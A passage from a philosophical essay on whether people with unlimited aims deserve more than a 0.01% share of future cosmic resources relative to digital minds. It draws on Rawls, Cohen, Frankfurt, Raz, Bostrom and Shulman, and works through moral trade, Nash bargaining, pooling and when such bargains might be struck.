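Cohen finds a tension between Rawls's view of tastes and his view of effort. Rawls refuses to reward people for working harder, because their willingness to work depends partly on lucky endowments and nobody can separate the luck from the striving. People are also only partly responsible for their tastes, yet Rawls leaves them to bear the full cost. Kaplow (2020) observes in *Choosing Expensive Tastes* that arguments for several rival theories use expensive tastes as examples. These examples show that satisfying everyone equally is a bad aim, but they don't show which aim should replace it.

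### Having enough

Harry Frankfurt rejected equality as a moral ideal. In 1987 he argued for the doctrine of sufficiency, which holds that it matters morally that each person has enough, not that everyone has the same. If ten people each need five units of a medicine to survive and there are only forty units, everyone would die with equal shares of four, but giving five units each to eight people would save those eight. For Frankfurt, having less than somebody else is not in itself grounds for complaint, and a person who has enough has no claim to more.

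Frankfurt's view does not necessarily defeat the temple-builder's case, because he meant more than a bare minimum by "enough". On his account, a person has enough money if he is content with what he has or if it would be reasonable for him to be content with it. He can have enough and still be unhappy, as long as more money would not relieve the unhappiness. The temple-builder is unhappy because his people have run out of stars, and more stars would relieve that for a while. So he has enough only if it would be reasonable for him to be content, and Scanlon found that kind of objective judgment hard to justify. The best reason to think he should be content may be that no share would ever content him, so his discontent is not evidence that this share is too small.

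Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) distinguishes satiable from insatiable principles. A principle is satiable if people can meet its demands completely. "Everyone should have enough to eat" is satiable, while "maximize happiness" is not.

Whether a principle is satiable doesn't depend on how much people want. "Everyone may worship freely" can be fully satisfied even if every believer wants endless temples, whereas "Create as many contented people as possible" can't be, even if each of those people wants very little. Unlimited desires lead to unlimited demands only under a principle of satisfying desires as far as possible, so the existence of people with linear aims is no reason to think that justice has no limit. Raz thought that what troubles us about inequality is usually that some people are hungry or ill, and those concerns weaken as people's lives improve.

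A satiable principle can still produce endless demands if the number of people it covers keeps growing. Shulman and Bostrom warn that rapid population growth among digital minds would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". Even if each new mind needed only a little, the total would keep rising. They describe a similar problem with voting, where if humans could make exact duplicates of themselves, elections would go to whoever could afford the most clones. One remedy would be to make the original share her vote with her copies. The equivalent rule for resources is the parental bond, discussed earlier along with the difficulties it raises for reproductive liberty.

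### Convictions that people did not choose

Cohen agrees with Dworkin that Louis should pay for his claret, but his reason is that Louis chose to develop the taste. Cohen thinks justice should remove disadvantages that come from bad luck but not those that come from choice. He compares Fred, who loves fishing and can afford it, with Paul, who loves photography and can't afford it. They have the same income, so by Dworkin's standard Paul has no complaint. But Cohen thinks Paul's community should subsidize his photography, because Paul can't help hating fishing.

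The argument is stronger for religion. Cohen points out that most people don't choose their religion any more than they choose their first language. A convinced believer can no more choose to stop believing than he can choose to stop believing that the world is round. If his faith calls for something that happens to be costly, the cost is a matter of bad luck. Cohen therefore doesn't find it very odd for the monument-builder to ask for public money on the ground that everyone should be equally able to worship.

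Cohen adds a restriction to deal with another of Scanlon's examples, a believer whose religion makes him feel guilty. It would be strange for this man to ask for compensation for his guilt, because he thinks he ought to feel it. Cohen's revised rule compensates people for disadvantages that they did not choose and would choose not to have. The temple-builder passes this test if he would be delighted for temples to cost nothing, but not if his religion demands temples *because* they are a sacrifice.

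Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, explains that by 2004 Cohen had gone further and thought people could deserve compensation even for tastes they had chosen, provided the tastes rested on a judgment about what is valuable. Making someone give up such a taste would demand "an alienation from what is deep in them". Cohen contrasted these tastes with his own liking for Diet Coke, which involved no particular approval of the drink.

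Knight replies that people rarely choose to develop a taste without making some judgment of value. Even a man who first tries Diet Coke out of curiosity has judged that its taste is worth finding out. If he qualifies for compensation too, almost everyone does, and Cohen's view again amounts to equality of welfare, with its problem about Louis. Knight thinks it is more promising to ask whether such judgments might reduce a person's responsibility for his taste.

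Cohen also came to stress whether people are responsible for the *expense* of their tastes. Knight's example is Steve, who learned to love steak when it cost £2, the same as a hamburger, and could not have foreseen that it would rise to £10. Expansionists could similarly say that their parents dreamed of settling an empty galaxy when nobody else had a use for it, and that the creation of digital minds has since brought competition for every star. This is a good argument for people who grew up with the aim and can't give it up, but a weaker one for anyone who adopts it now, knowing that digital minds may want the same stars.

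Even so, Cohen's reply supports only a limited claim. He proposes that people should be as equal as other values allow, so he is not committed to supplying temples indefinitely. He also counts both resources and welfare as advantages, and a man with a hundred million times today's average wealth is not badly off in resources. Compared with other humans under C, the man might be entitled to somewhat more of the human share. But showing that humans together should have more than 0.01% would require comparing humans with digital minds.

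### Projects that make up a life

Another defence of large aims begins with Bernard Williams's criticism of utilitarianism. In a 1973 essay he imagined George, an unemployed chemist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he deeply opposes. If he refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and do more harm. A utilitarian would tell George to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as one more item in a calculation, and so attacks his integrity by separating his actions from his convictions. Williams later wrote of "ground projects", which give a person a reason to go on living.

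For some people, carrying a faith to every inhabited world could be such a project. They need not agree that calculating total welfare settles what they should do. In their introduction to the volume that contains Rawls's essay, Sen and Williams wrote that it begs a large question to assume that rationality requires a person to judge all her decisions by a single criterion.

But George asks other people to let him refuse a job, not to fund a rival laboratory. Williams's argument likewise gives the missionary a strong reason to resist anyone who wants her to abandon her faith or work against it, and a much weaker reason to demand ten thousand times as many stars. It also protects other people's projects from hers. The argument has most force against policy B, which would give super-beneficiaries everything. Humans who had to hand over the means of living a human life because others could use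 those means better would be in George's position, however modest their ambitions.

### Claims that do not depend on appetite

People sometimes have a claim to a thing because they owned it first or made it. Such claims could be large, but they don't depend on how ambitious the person is.

Humans own little of what C divides. The Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, so 0.01% of the Sun's output is about 200,000 times what owning the whole planet would provide. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to claim territory beyond Earth. Bostrom and Shulman note that nearly all future resources lie in space, even counting only the solar system, and conclude that existing property arrangements are not a stable basis for dividing them.

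Humans might acquire the rest by getting there first. On John Locke's theory, a person comes to own unowned land by working it, if she leaves "enough and as good" for others and takes no more than she can use before it spoils. Wanting more helps her claim a little, because someone with endless uses for land never wastes any. But she must also leave enough and as good for others, and she couldn't do that if she took every star.

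Nearly all the wealth in C depends on digital minds, so having created them may seem a better basis for a claim than wanting more. Bostrom and Shulman accept that developers and investors could fairly earn sizable returns. But parents do not own the income of the daughter they raised, and Bostrom and Shulman think creators have obligations to the AIs they make, if those AIs have moral status. They add that AIs that turn out well may be due compensation for the great benefits they bring to others. A creator's claim would also belong to whoever did the creating, regardless of how much they wanted, so an engineer who wanted only a cottage could claim a fortune while a temple-builder who had no part in the work would gain nothing.

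Bostrom and Shulman think the dead should perhaps also count as equal beneficiaries of humanity's allocation, because we may be able to benefit them by carrying out their wishes. About 109 billion people have died, so equal treatment would leave today's eight billion with about 7% of the human share. They more cautiously suggest giving the dead something over 1%.

Contractarian theories base justice on terms that the parties would agree to. Some of them suggest that humans would be entitled to a large share of resources if they held great power over digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom warn that weighting people's interests by their bargaining power comes close to "might makes right". What people could gain by bargaining is a separate question from what they are owed, and an entitlement based on power would last only as long as the power did.

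### Do digital minds have a better claim?

If wanting more doesn't give a human a claim to more, a defender of C has to explain why a super-beneficiary's ability to benefit gives it a claim to more. The answer depends on whether the benefit is a satisfied preference, a met need or an increase in welfare.

Suppose an engineer designs a mind that longs for a galaxy full of sculptures. Every argument against the temple-builder also applies to this mind, and it is unclear what would make its longing stronger than his. Standard decision theory measures the strength of a preference only against the same agent's other preferences, so multiplying all the numbers that represent a mind's preferences by a thousand does not make its wants stronger. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, some methods put different minds on a common scale by giving each an equal say, but these might give a digital thermostat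 as much weight as a complex mind.

Another reason not to let preferences create claims is that anyone who could manufacture wants could then manufacture claims. A company could build a billion minds that sincerely wanted to own its products. Cohen's exception for choice would not rule out their claims, because they never chose to want the products.

Digital minds often have the stronger claim based on need. A digital mind whose owner would erase it to make room for a more productive one surely has a more urgent claim to go on living than a human has to another star, and anyone who uses Scanlon's argument against the temple-builder should acknowledge this. But the needs of digital minds are limited too, and once all existing ones are secure and living well, urgency gives them no claim to the rest of the galaxy. Nor does urgency justify creating more of them, because a mind that is never created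 has no needs.

The term "super-beneficiary" refers to welfare, which differs from appetite. A person can consistently care how much pain or joy somebody feels while disregarding how much he wants a temple. But an ability to gain welfare does not settle how much anyone should get. Suppose a digital mind gets 1,000 times as much welfare from each unit of resources as a human does, and that welfare rises in proportion to resources for both. If they share a fixed stock, maximizing total welfare gives the human nothing, while equalizing welfare gives the human 99.9% of the stock.

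Cohen's view somewhat favours the human. He discusses Jude, another of Dworkin's characters, who needs very little to be happy but then reads Hemingway and develops a desire to watch bullfights. Even with the new desire, Jude needs less money than other people to be as happy as they are. Cohen would let him have the fare to Spain, but thinks Jude could reasonably accept somewhat less than the normal income because he gets so much happiness from so little. A super-beneficiary is like Jude in this way, but gets far more happiness from the same resources.

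The ability to benefit supports a claim to most of the universe only if we also accept a rule that adds up benefits. Anyone who accepts that rule has to apply it to humans too, including uploaded humans who could use extra hardware to live more subjective years. Someone who also measures welfare by satisfied preferences has to count the temple-builder's disappointment as a loss, but could outweigh it with few resources by creating minds whose wishes are easy to grant.

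Supporters of the total view can avoid talking about claims by saying that a universe full of happy digital minds would be *better*, whether or not those minds have a right to it. That is consistent, but an expansionist can also say that a galaxy settled by humans would be better. The two sides then disagree about what is valuable, and neither can accuse the other of taking more than a fair share merely by pointing to how much good the resources would do.

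### A protected share as a compromise

Shulman and Bostrom defend a protected human share as a "wise practical compromise" that allows for moral uncertainty and makes conflict less likely, even if the true moral theory would favour some other arrangement. They do not claim that humans deserve 0.01%. They point out that most people already accept protecting minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

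The reasons for protecting these groups differ. Elderly and disabled people need the help they get, but humanity could meet all its needs with far less than 0.01%. The royal family is a closer comparison, since it keeps a privileged position largely because it has long held one and the country can easily afford it. In 2023–24 the government's main grant to the monarchy was £86 million, about 0.003% of national income. This suggests that a rich society would tolerate a small privilege without a deep justification. It is weaker evidence that the privilege is fair, and many republicans think it is not.

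Shulman and Bostrom recognise this danger. They warn that people have used similar reasoning to justify the oppression and abuse of both humans and animals, and they ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They answer in part that many digital minds will differ greatly from us, and that treating very different beings differently need not be unfair. But this does not excuse treating a close digital copy of a human brain worse than the original, or discounting a digital mind's interests when its differences from us make its needs weightier than ours.

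Even a small human share could give each person an enormous privilege. With a trillion trillion digital minds, every human under C would have about 12 billion times as much as the average digital mind. Frankfurt's doctrine could defend this if every digital mind had enough, but an expansionist who used that defense could not then reject the doctrine when others used it to limit her own share. If many digital minds were living short or miserable lives, giving each human a hundred million times today's average wealth would be very hard to justify.

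The reasons for compromise give large human aims some weight. Bostrom and Shulman want a broad range of values, including religious ones, to have some influence on the future. A person who is unsure which values are correct might set aside resources for temples in case they matter more than she thinks. How much she sets aside should depend on how likely that is and how much would be at stake, and the temple builder's enthusiasm is at most weak evidence about either.

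Shulman and Bostrom think the case for a protected share would be stronger if digital minds endorsed it, and they consider designing minds that would. Genetically engineering a child's preferences would trouble many people, but Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds differ in two ways. A programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone. A digital mind might also support human interests without the inner conflict that an engineered human could suffer.

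These differences may make the design permissible, but the endorsement is still not good evidence that the arrangement is fair. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent may not protect an AI's interests when someone has engineered it to consent. A designer could also produce minds that approved of humans getting 50% of resources, or none. Their approval would help keep the peace, but humans would still need a reason for their share that minds not designed to accept it could also recognize.

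## Could a different division satisfy both sides?

People who disagree about what each is owed may still find a division they all prefer to fighting. Policy C is one such attempt, but it offers people with linear aims only 0.01% of what they want. Other divisions might offer them more without making digital minds much worse off, because one side may care a great deal about something that hardly matters to the other.

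### Trade between moral views

Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, imagines two friends. Victoria is a vegetarian who wants fewer animals to suffer. Paul gives a tenth of his income to relieve poverty and thinks animals don't matter morally. Victoria offers to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Paul gets several hundred dollars a year for the poor in return for a small inconvenience, and Victoria roughly doubles her effect on animal suffering for a modest sum. Neither changes the other's mind, but both think the deal makes the world better. Ord calls this moral trade, which is trade that is possible only because the parties' moral views differ.

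Two sides can trade even when their aims conflict. In another of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights and Christopher plans to give the same amount to a campaign for gun control. The gifts would largely cancel out, so they give the money to Oxfam instead, a charity they both support. Humans and digital minds who each planned to use a galaxy's resources to defeat the other could likewise free both galaxies for other uses.

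Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to the whole reachable universe. Suppose the common-sense utopia described earlier would almost fully satisfy most people, while a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could build its utopia in the Milky Way and leave every other galaxy to the total utilitarians. By Forethought's count of 20 billion galaxies, the total utilitarians would give up one part in 20 billion of what they want, far less than the one part in ten thousand they give up under C. MacAskill also describes a version in which environmentalists keep the Earth and utilitarians spread to distant galaxies.

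These deals work because one side's aim is satiable, but other differences can help too. Someone who wants to benefit people alive today could sell her claim to a distant galaxy to a buyer who doesn't mind waiting. The two sides may also want different kinds of resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the analogy of a multimillionaire who wants every Roman coin bearing Julius Caesar's portrait. He can buy most of them with a tiny share of the world's wealth because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, a religious group that wanted to build only on ringed planets might be able to buy nearly all of them if nobody else cared much about rings.

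### One use for two aims

Two parties with linear aims usually have little to trade. If a temple-builder and a supporter of the total view each value all stars equally, one can gain a star only if the other loses one. Having similar aims may not help. In an example from Forethought, Annie and Bob both care about worship but worship different gods, and no single act can serve both. Either of them would find it easier to trade with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

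The exception is what Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good, a single use of resources that serves two aims well. For instance, people who value only bliss and people who value mainly wisdom could together create minds that are both blissful and wise.

Some arithmetic shows how much a hybrid good could change C. Suppose that, per unit of resources, it achieves a fraction *u* of the best possible value for a linear human aim and a fraction *d* of the best possible value for the digital minds' linear aim. Under C, digital minds give up 0.01% of what they could have had. If they make the same sacrifice by converting resources to the hybrid good, and use the rest as they like, the human aim achieves

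0.0001 × *u*/(1 − *d*)

of its maximum, as long as *d* is no higher than 0.9999. This is better for humans than C whenever *u* + *d* is above 1.

Digital minds, for example, need buildings for their computers, and those buildings could be temples. Suppose the temple-builder thinks a temple with a computer inside is half as good as an ordinary one, so *u* is 0.5. If building in this style reduces digital minds' efficiency by 1%, they can build this way with 1% of all resources, and he gets 0.5% of what he wants, fifty times as much as under C. If it reduces their efficiency by only 0.01%, every data centre in the universe can be a temple, and he gets 50%.

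He may not accept such temples. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that hybrid goods will help linear aims much, because each aim is likely to have a very specific best use of resources. For example, if the most efficient computer is a featureless cloud of dust, *d* is low for anything that looks like a temple.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* gives a less extreme case, in which one group wants to end the suffering of wild animals and another, the deep ecologists, wants to preserve nature. They could agree to get rid of 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, and to keep some of everything. If the ecologists think this is 60% as good as complete victory, each side gets a value of 60 for certain instead of an even chance of 100 or nothing.

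Getting people to contribute to a hybrid good becomes harder when there are many parties. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* describes a hypothetical good called consensium that people with different values all support. Each person would still prefer that everyone else contributed while she spent her own resources on simulations of herself. Governments have usually solved this problem by forcing people to contribute, so a future in which everyone fully controlled their own stars might produce very little consensium.

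### What bargainers would agree on

When both sides can gain from a deal, they still have to decide how much each gains. The Nash solution, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, is the agreement that maximizes the product of the parties' gains. A party's gain is the value it gets from the agreement minus its fallback, the value it would get without one.

Let total resources be 1, and suppose that both sides get nothing if they fail to agree. Humans receive *x* and digital minds, who have a linear aim, receive 1 − *x*. Suppose the human aim is satiable, with a value of *x*/(*x* + *k*), where *k* is the amount of resources that gives humans half of the most they could want. The Nash solution maximizes

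(1 − *x*) × *x*/(*x* + *k*).

The product is largest when *x*² + 2*kx* − *k* = 0, so *x* is roughly the square root of *k*. If *k* is one in a million, humans receive about 0.1% of resources, and each side gets 99.9% of the most it could have.

If *k* is one in a hundred million, Nash's rule gives humans 0.01%, the same as under C. With the trillionfold growth of the earlier example, people with this *k* would need 10,000 times today's average wealth to be half satisfied. So C is about what Nash's rule would give people whose wants are large but satiable.

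If the human aim is also linear, the product is *x*(1 − *x*), and each side receives half. The table also includes square-root and logarithmic aims. The logarithmic case assumes trillionfold growth and a human fallback of today's wealth.

| Human aim | Human share | Human value, as a share of the maximum | Digital minds' value, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satiable, with *k* at one in a million | 0.1% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
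| Logarithm | 3.9% | 88% | 96% |
| Square root | 33% | 58% | 67% |
| Linear | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Humans with linear aims would therefore bargain for 5,000 times as much as C gives them, if their fallback were as strong as the digital minds'. But their fallback may be weaker. Suppose that without a deal, digital minds could take 99% of everything and leave humans nothing. An agreement would then save only the remaining 1%, which two linear parties would split, giving humans 0.5%. If digital minds could take 99.98%, humans would get 0.01%. The share in C could thus result from a bargain with humans who have a strong fallback but want little, or with humans who have linear aims but a weak fallback. Because a party can gain by weakening the other side's fallback, it might also threaten to create things the other side abhors. Forethought calculates that using just 1% of all resources to carry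 out such threats could make the future worse than nothing, if bad things count 100 times as much as good ones.

The result also depends on who counts as a party. An even split assumes that humans bargain as one group and digital minds as another. If each human and digital mind bargained separately, and all had linear aims and the same fallback, everyone would receive an equal share, as in Dworkin's auction. With 80 trillion digital minds, humans together would again receive 0.01% of resources.

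*Gains from trade* objects that multiplying the parties' values makes no intrinsic sense. The main alternative, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. In the satiable case, it leads to the same equation as Nash's formula and the same 0.1%. It gives humans 38% with a square-root aim and 50% with a linear one. The pattern in the table therefore doesn't depend on Nash's formula, although neither rule shows whether wanting more justifies a bigger share.

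### The reward for seeming insatiable

If negotiators can't check what people want, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. It helps to claim that one's returns never diminish, but not that one wants everything ten times as intensely. *Scale invariance versus translation variance in Nash bargaining problem* (2011) explains that Nash's solution doesn't change when the parties multiply their values by a constant.

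If the satiable humans in the table pretend to have a linear aim, their share of the universe rises from 0.1% to 50%, and the digital minds' share falls from 99.9% to 50%. Yet measured by the humans' true aim, the value they get rises only from 99.9% to 99.9998% of the maximum.

It would not help a human to claim an aim even more demanding than a linear one. If she insisted that her project was worthless unless she got everything, the parties could offer her a lottery with a 50% chance of everything. That chance is worth no more to her than half the universe is to a person with a linear aim. Ord suggests lotteries for similar cases, in which two people each prefer their own project but could achieve more by both working on one.

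Ord also describes a problem he calls counterfactual trust. Victoria can check whether Paul eats meat, but she can't as easily tell whether he would have become a vegetarian anyway. A person who didn't care about animals might even start eating meat so somebody would pay him to stop. Similarly, people might cultivate enormous ambitions before the bargaining began, and digital minds could build new minds whose linear aims were sincere. Bostrom and Shulman expect that engineers will eventually be able to inspect the motives of AIs, and perhaps of humans. Such inspection would expose people who lied about their aims, but it wouldn't detect that others had deliberately made themselves insatiable.

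Satiable people gain so little from lying that a mild penalty should deter them. A 1% chance of losing a tenth of everything they value would cancel the gain in the example. It would not deter people who really have linear aims, and it shouldn't, since they are telling the truth.

Another remedy is to fix each side's share first and let people trade afterwards, though somebody has to choose those shares. *Nash Bargaining versus Market Outcomes* (Singh 2004) shows that bargaining and markets respond differently to what people own at the start and to how quickly extra resources lose value to them. If there is only one kind of resource, there is nothing to trade, so each side keeps its original share and gains nothing by pretending to want more.

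### Pooling the human share

C fixes what humans receive as a group, but it doesn't require them to divide it equally. Suppose 1% of humans have linear aims and the rest can satisfy their wants with a negligible part of the human share. If the others leave what they don't want, each person with a linear aim can have up to 100 times an equal portion. In the worked example, an equal portion is a hundred million times today's average. If the other 99% each kept a million times today's average, each person with a linear aim would have about 99 equal portions.

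Pooling helps someone who wants as many oak forests as possible, and it takes nothing from digital minds. But the whole pool is only 0.01% of all resources. If everyone with linear aims wanted the same thing, they would achieve 0.01% of the possible maximum instead of 0.0001%.

The others may also want to keep what they have. A person with a logarithmic aim always has some use for more, but she might give up a lot for something small. If she gave up nine-tenths of a hundred-million-fold fortune, she would lose one of her eight units of value, and she might accept that in exchange for a house in a place she loved. Positional aims are more of an obstacle. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) points out that one person's desire to be the richest has a limit, but the same desire in many people creates unlimited demand. People who want to be the richest would not leave anything in the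 pool while their rivals were still taking from it.

Pooling also helps less as linear aims become more common. If half of all humans have them, pooling can give each of those people at most twice an equal portion. If great wealth brings out a weak linear aim in nearly everyone, as an earlier section suggested it might, pooling could give each of them barely more than an equal portion.

### Places that humans care about

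Choosing better places for humans might do more for expansionists than giving humans a larger share. If the division covers the whole reachable universe, 0.01% of its 20 billion galaxies is two million galaxies. Humans could take all of the Milky Way and still have nearly two million others. A person who wants humans to settle this galaxy would get everything she wants, whereas applying C to the Milky Way alone would give humans only one star in ten thousand.

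Bostrom and Shulman note that on total views, good things count equally whenever and wherever they happen, so supporters of these views might mostly influence what happens in faraway galaxies in the distant future. Digital minds who care about their own lives may be less willing to leave. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light-years away. To a mind that runs a thousand times as fast as ours, the journey would last at least 2.5 billion years, unless someone paused the mind on the way. Such minds would have good reason to demand a place near home, at least for a time.

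Even if digital minds stay, humans could live at every star in the galaxy. The two sides would only have to divide each star's energy rather than the stars themselves. If humans had 0.01% of the output of *every* star, each star like the Sun would give them the 200,000 Earths' worth of sunlight mentioned earlier. This division gives humans no more total energy than C does, but it lets an expansionist see humans living everywhere.

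Giving humans a share at every star raises some practical difficulties. Not every star has a planet that suits humans, although people could build habitats. Digital minds might also value planets more than sunlight, because they could turn planets into computers. The Earth has about 0.2% of the mass of the solar system's planets, so leaving one such planet at every star might deprive digital minds of about twenty times the share that C reserves for humans. Humans at each star would also have neighbours 9,999 times as rich as they are, who could block their light.

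Dividing each star also does nothing for someone who wants as many humans as possible, because humans receive the same total energy. It doesn't satisfy someone who wants humans to have the galaxy to themselves, either.

### A share or a stock

The divisions considered so far give humans a share of the economy, which grows as the economy does. An agreement could instead promise them a stock, a fixed amount such as a thousand times today's wealth. People with satiable aims might prefer this. By the formula 1 − 1/*w*, a thousandfold increase gives them 99.9% of what they want, and they would have it even if growth were slower than expected. A 0.01% share would be worth that much only once the economy had grown to ten million times its present size.

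For linear aims, the stock is much worse than the share. After trillionfold growth, a stock of a thousand times today's wealth would be a billionth of the total, and the 0.01% share would be worth 100,000 times as much. Humans could ask for whichever is larger. This would protect them from the poverty that C would cause in its early stages and still let them benefit from later growth. Digital minds would have to pay more than 0.01% at first, when they could least afford it. If the economy had grown only a hundredfold, the stock would be larger than the whole economy, so the guarantee would have to start lower and rise.

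A stock also leaves its owners weaker over time relative to the other side. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a society with access to the resources of space could quickly dwarf one without such access, and eventually leave it powerless in a conflict. With a share, the ratio between the two sides stays the same, but at 9,999 to 1 humans would still need something other than their own strength to protect them.

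A share gives humans a reason to want digital minds to prosper. But someone has to measure the whole economy to calculate 0.01% of it, and the economy may span millions of light-years and consist mostly of things humans can't understand. Stars and energy are much easier to measure than wealth, so a share of natural resources would probably cause fewer disputes than a share of income.

### Digital minds that share human aims

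People could change what digital minds want instead of how much humans get. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who live well and want to maintain the arrangement, including when they design the next generation. These minds would protect the human share. They could also have some of the same aims as humans, which would make hybrid goods far more common.

If digital minds love temples as much as the temple-builder does, they may value a computer inside a temple more than a bare computer. They would then build temples with the 99.99% of resources that humans don't control, and he could get nearly everything he wants, as long as he doesn't mind who builds them. If he wants his own people to build them, the outcome depends on whether he accepts the digital minds as his people. Similarly, a couple who want many descendants would have to decide whether digital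 children count.

Bostrom and Shulman think it is generally acceptable to design AIs with particular motives, and they recommend creating minds whose preferences don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population. The objection is that a designer could engineer consent and so make exploitation look voluntary, even for AIs as capable as human adults. An unusually compliant mind could also copy itself to meet demand for obedient workers, until its copies formed a huge exploited underclass. Bostrom and Shulman therefore say we should try to avoid creating minds that are likely to be miserable, even if those minds would approve of having been created.

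This objection is strongest against creating minds that suffer, or give up what is good for them, because a designer made them willing to. It is weaker against creating a mind that enjoys temples and lives well, since that mind makes no sacrifice and its designer had to give it some preferences anyway. But if the designer also made the mind unable to question its love of temples, the designer would be doing something most people would condemn in a parent. If the mind is free to reconsider, the temple-builder has no guarantee that it will still care about temples after a thousand years.

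The designers would also have to choose whose aims to build into digital minds. Followers of each religion would want the minds to share their faith, and a family that wanted countless descendants would want the minds to be its own descendants. If each group could make as many minds as it liked, humans would compete for the digital minds' share of resources by creating minds with their own aims. Agreeing on which aims to include could be as hard as agreeing on how to divide the stars, though people might settle for aims that many of them share, such as a love of music or an interest in human history.

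### When to make the bargain

Forethought points out that people with both satiable wants and a linear aim may make very different bargains before and after they become rich.

Suppose human value is *x*/(*x* + *k*) + 0.1*x*, with *k* still at one in a million. Comfort and security can give humans almost 1 unit of value, while their linear aim would give them only 0.1 even if they got the whole universe. If they bargain while they are poor and would get nothing without a deal, they care mostly about comfort. Nash's solution then gives them about 0.1% of resources, roughly what they would get if they had no linear aim.

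Now suppose humans already have that 0.1% and will keep it even if the talks fail. More resources would hardly make them more comfortable, so nearly all they can gain from an agreement is progress on the linear aim. If the digital minds would still get nothing without an agreement, humans end up with just under 50% of all resources. They would still get about 45% if their linear aim were ten times weaker, but only about 3% if it were a million times weaker, because the little comfort they could still gain would then matter more than the linear aim.

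Digital minds would therefore do better to bargain early, while humans with faint linear aims would do better to wait, as long as they kept their bargaining power. But humans could easily lose that power while waiting. If digital minds became able to take 99.98% of the remaining resources without a deal, humans would gain only another 0.01% by agreeing to one.

An early agreement has to survive that change in power. Bostrom and Shulman suggest "treaty bots", AIs that enforce an agreement permanently. Two sides that distrust each other could build one together, or the less capable side could design it and the more capable side could inspect it. The second method makes it harder for the more capable side to hide a flaw, but it fails if the less capable side can't build a good enough one.

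Early bargaining could also make it easier to agree on pooling. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that none of us yet knows what we would want after full reflection, so people may be more willing to accept the results of a fair process now than after they find out. A woman who thinks she has a 1% chance of ending up with a linear aim could promise to leave whatever she doesn't need to the people who do end up with one. She would lose almost nothing if her wants prove modest, and could receive up to 100 times an equal share if they don't.

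But early agreements can also make mistakes permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* proposes a temporary ban on settling or acquiring resources in space, and clauses that would require governments to renew major treaties on space and digital rights. Humans might combine this delay with an early guarantee of a comfortable life for everyone, and decide later how to divide the distant galaxies. But that would put humans in the position of the second calculation, where they are already comfortable and have little but their linear aims left to bargain for. Anyone negotiating for digital minds would then have a reason to refuse the guarantee unless humans agreed on the division of the galaxies at the same time.
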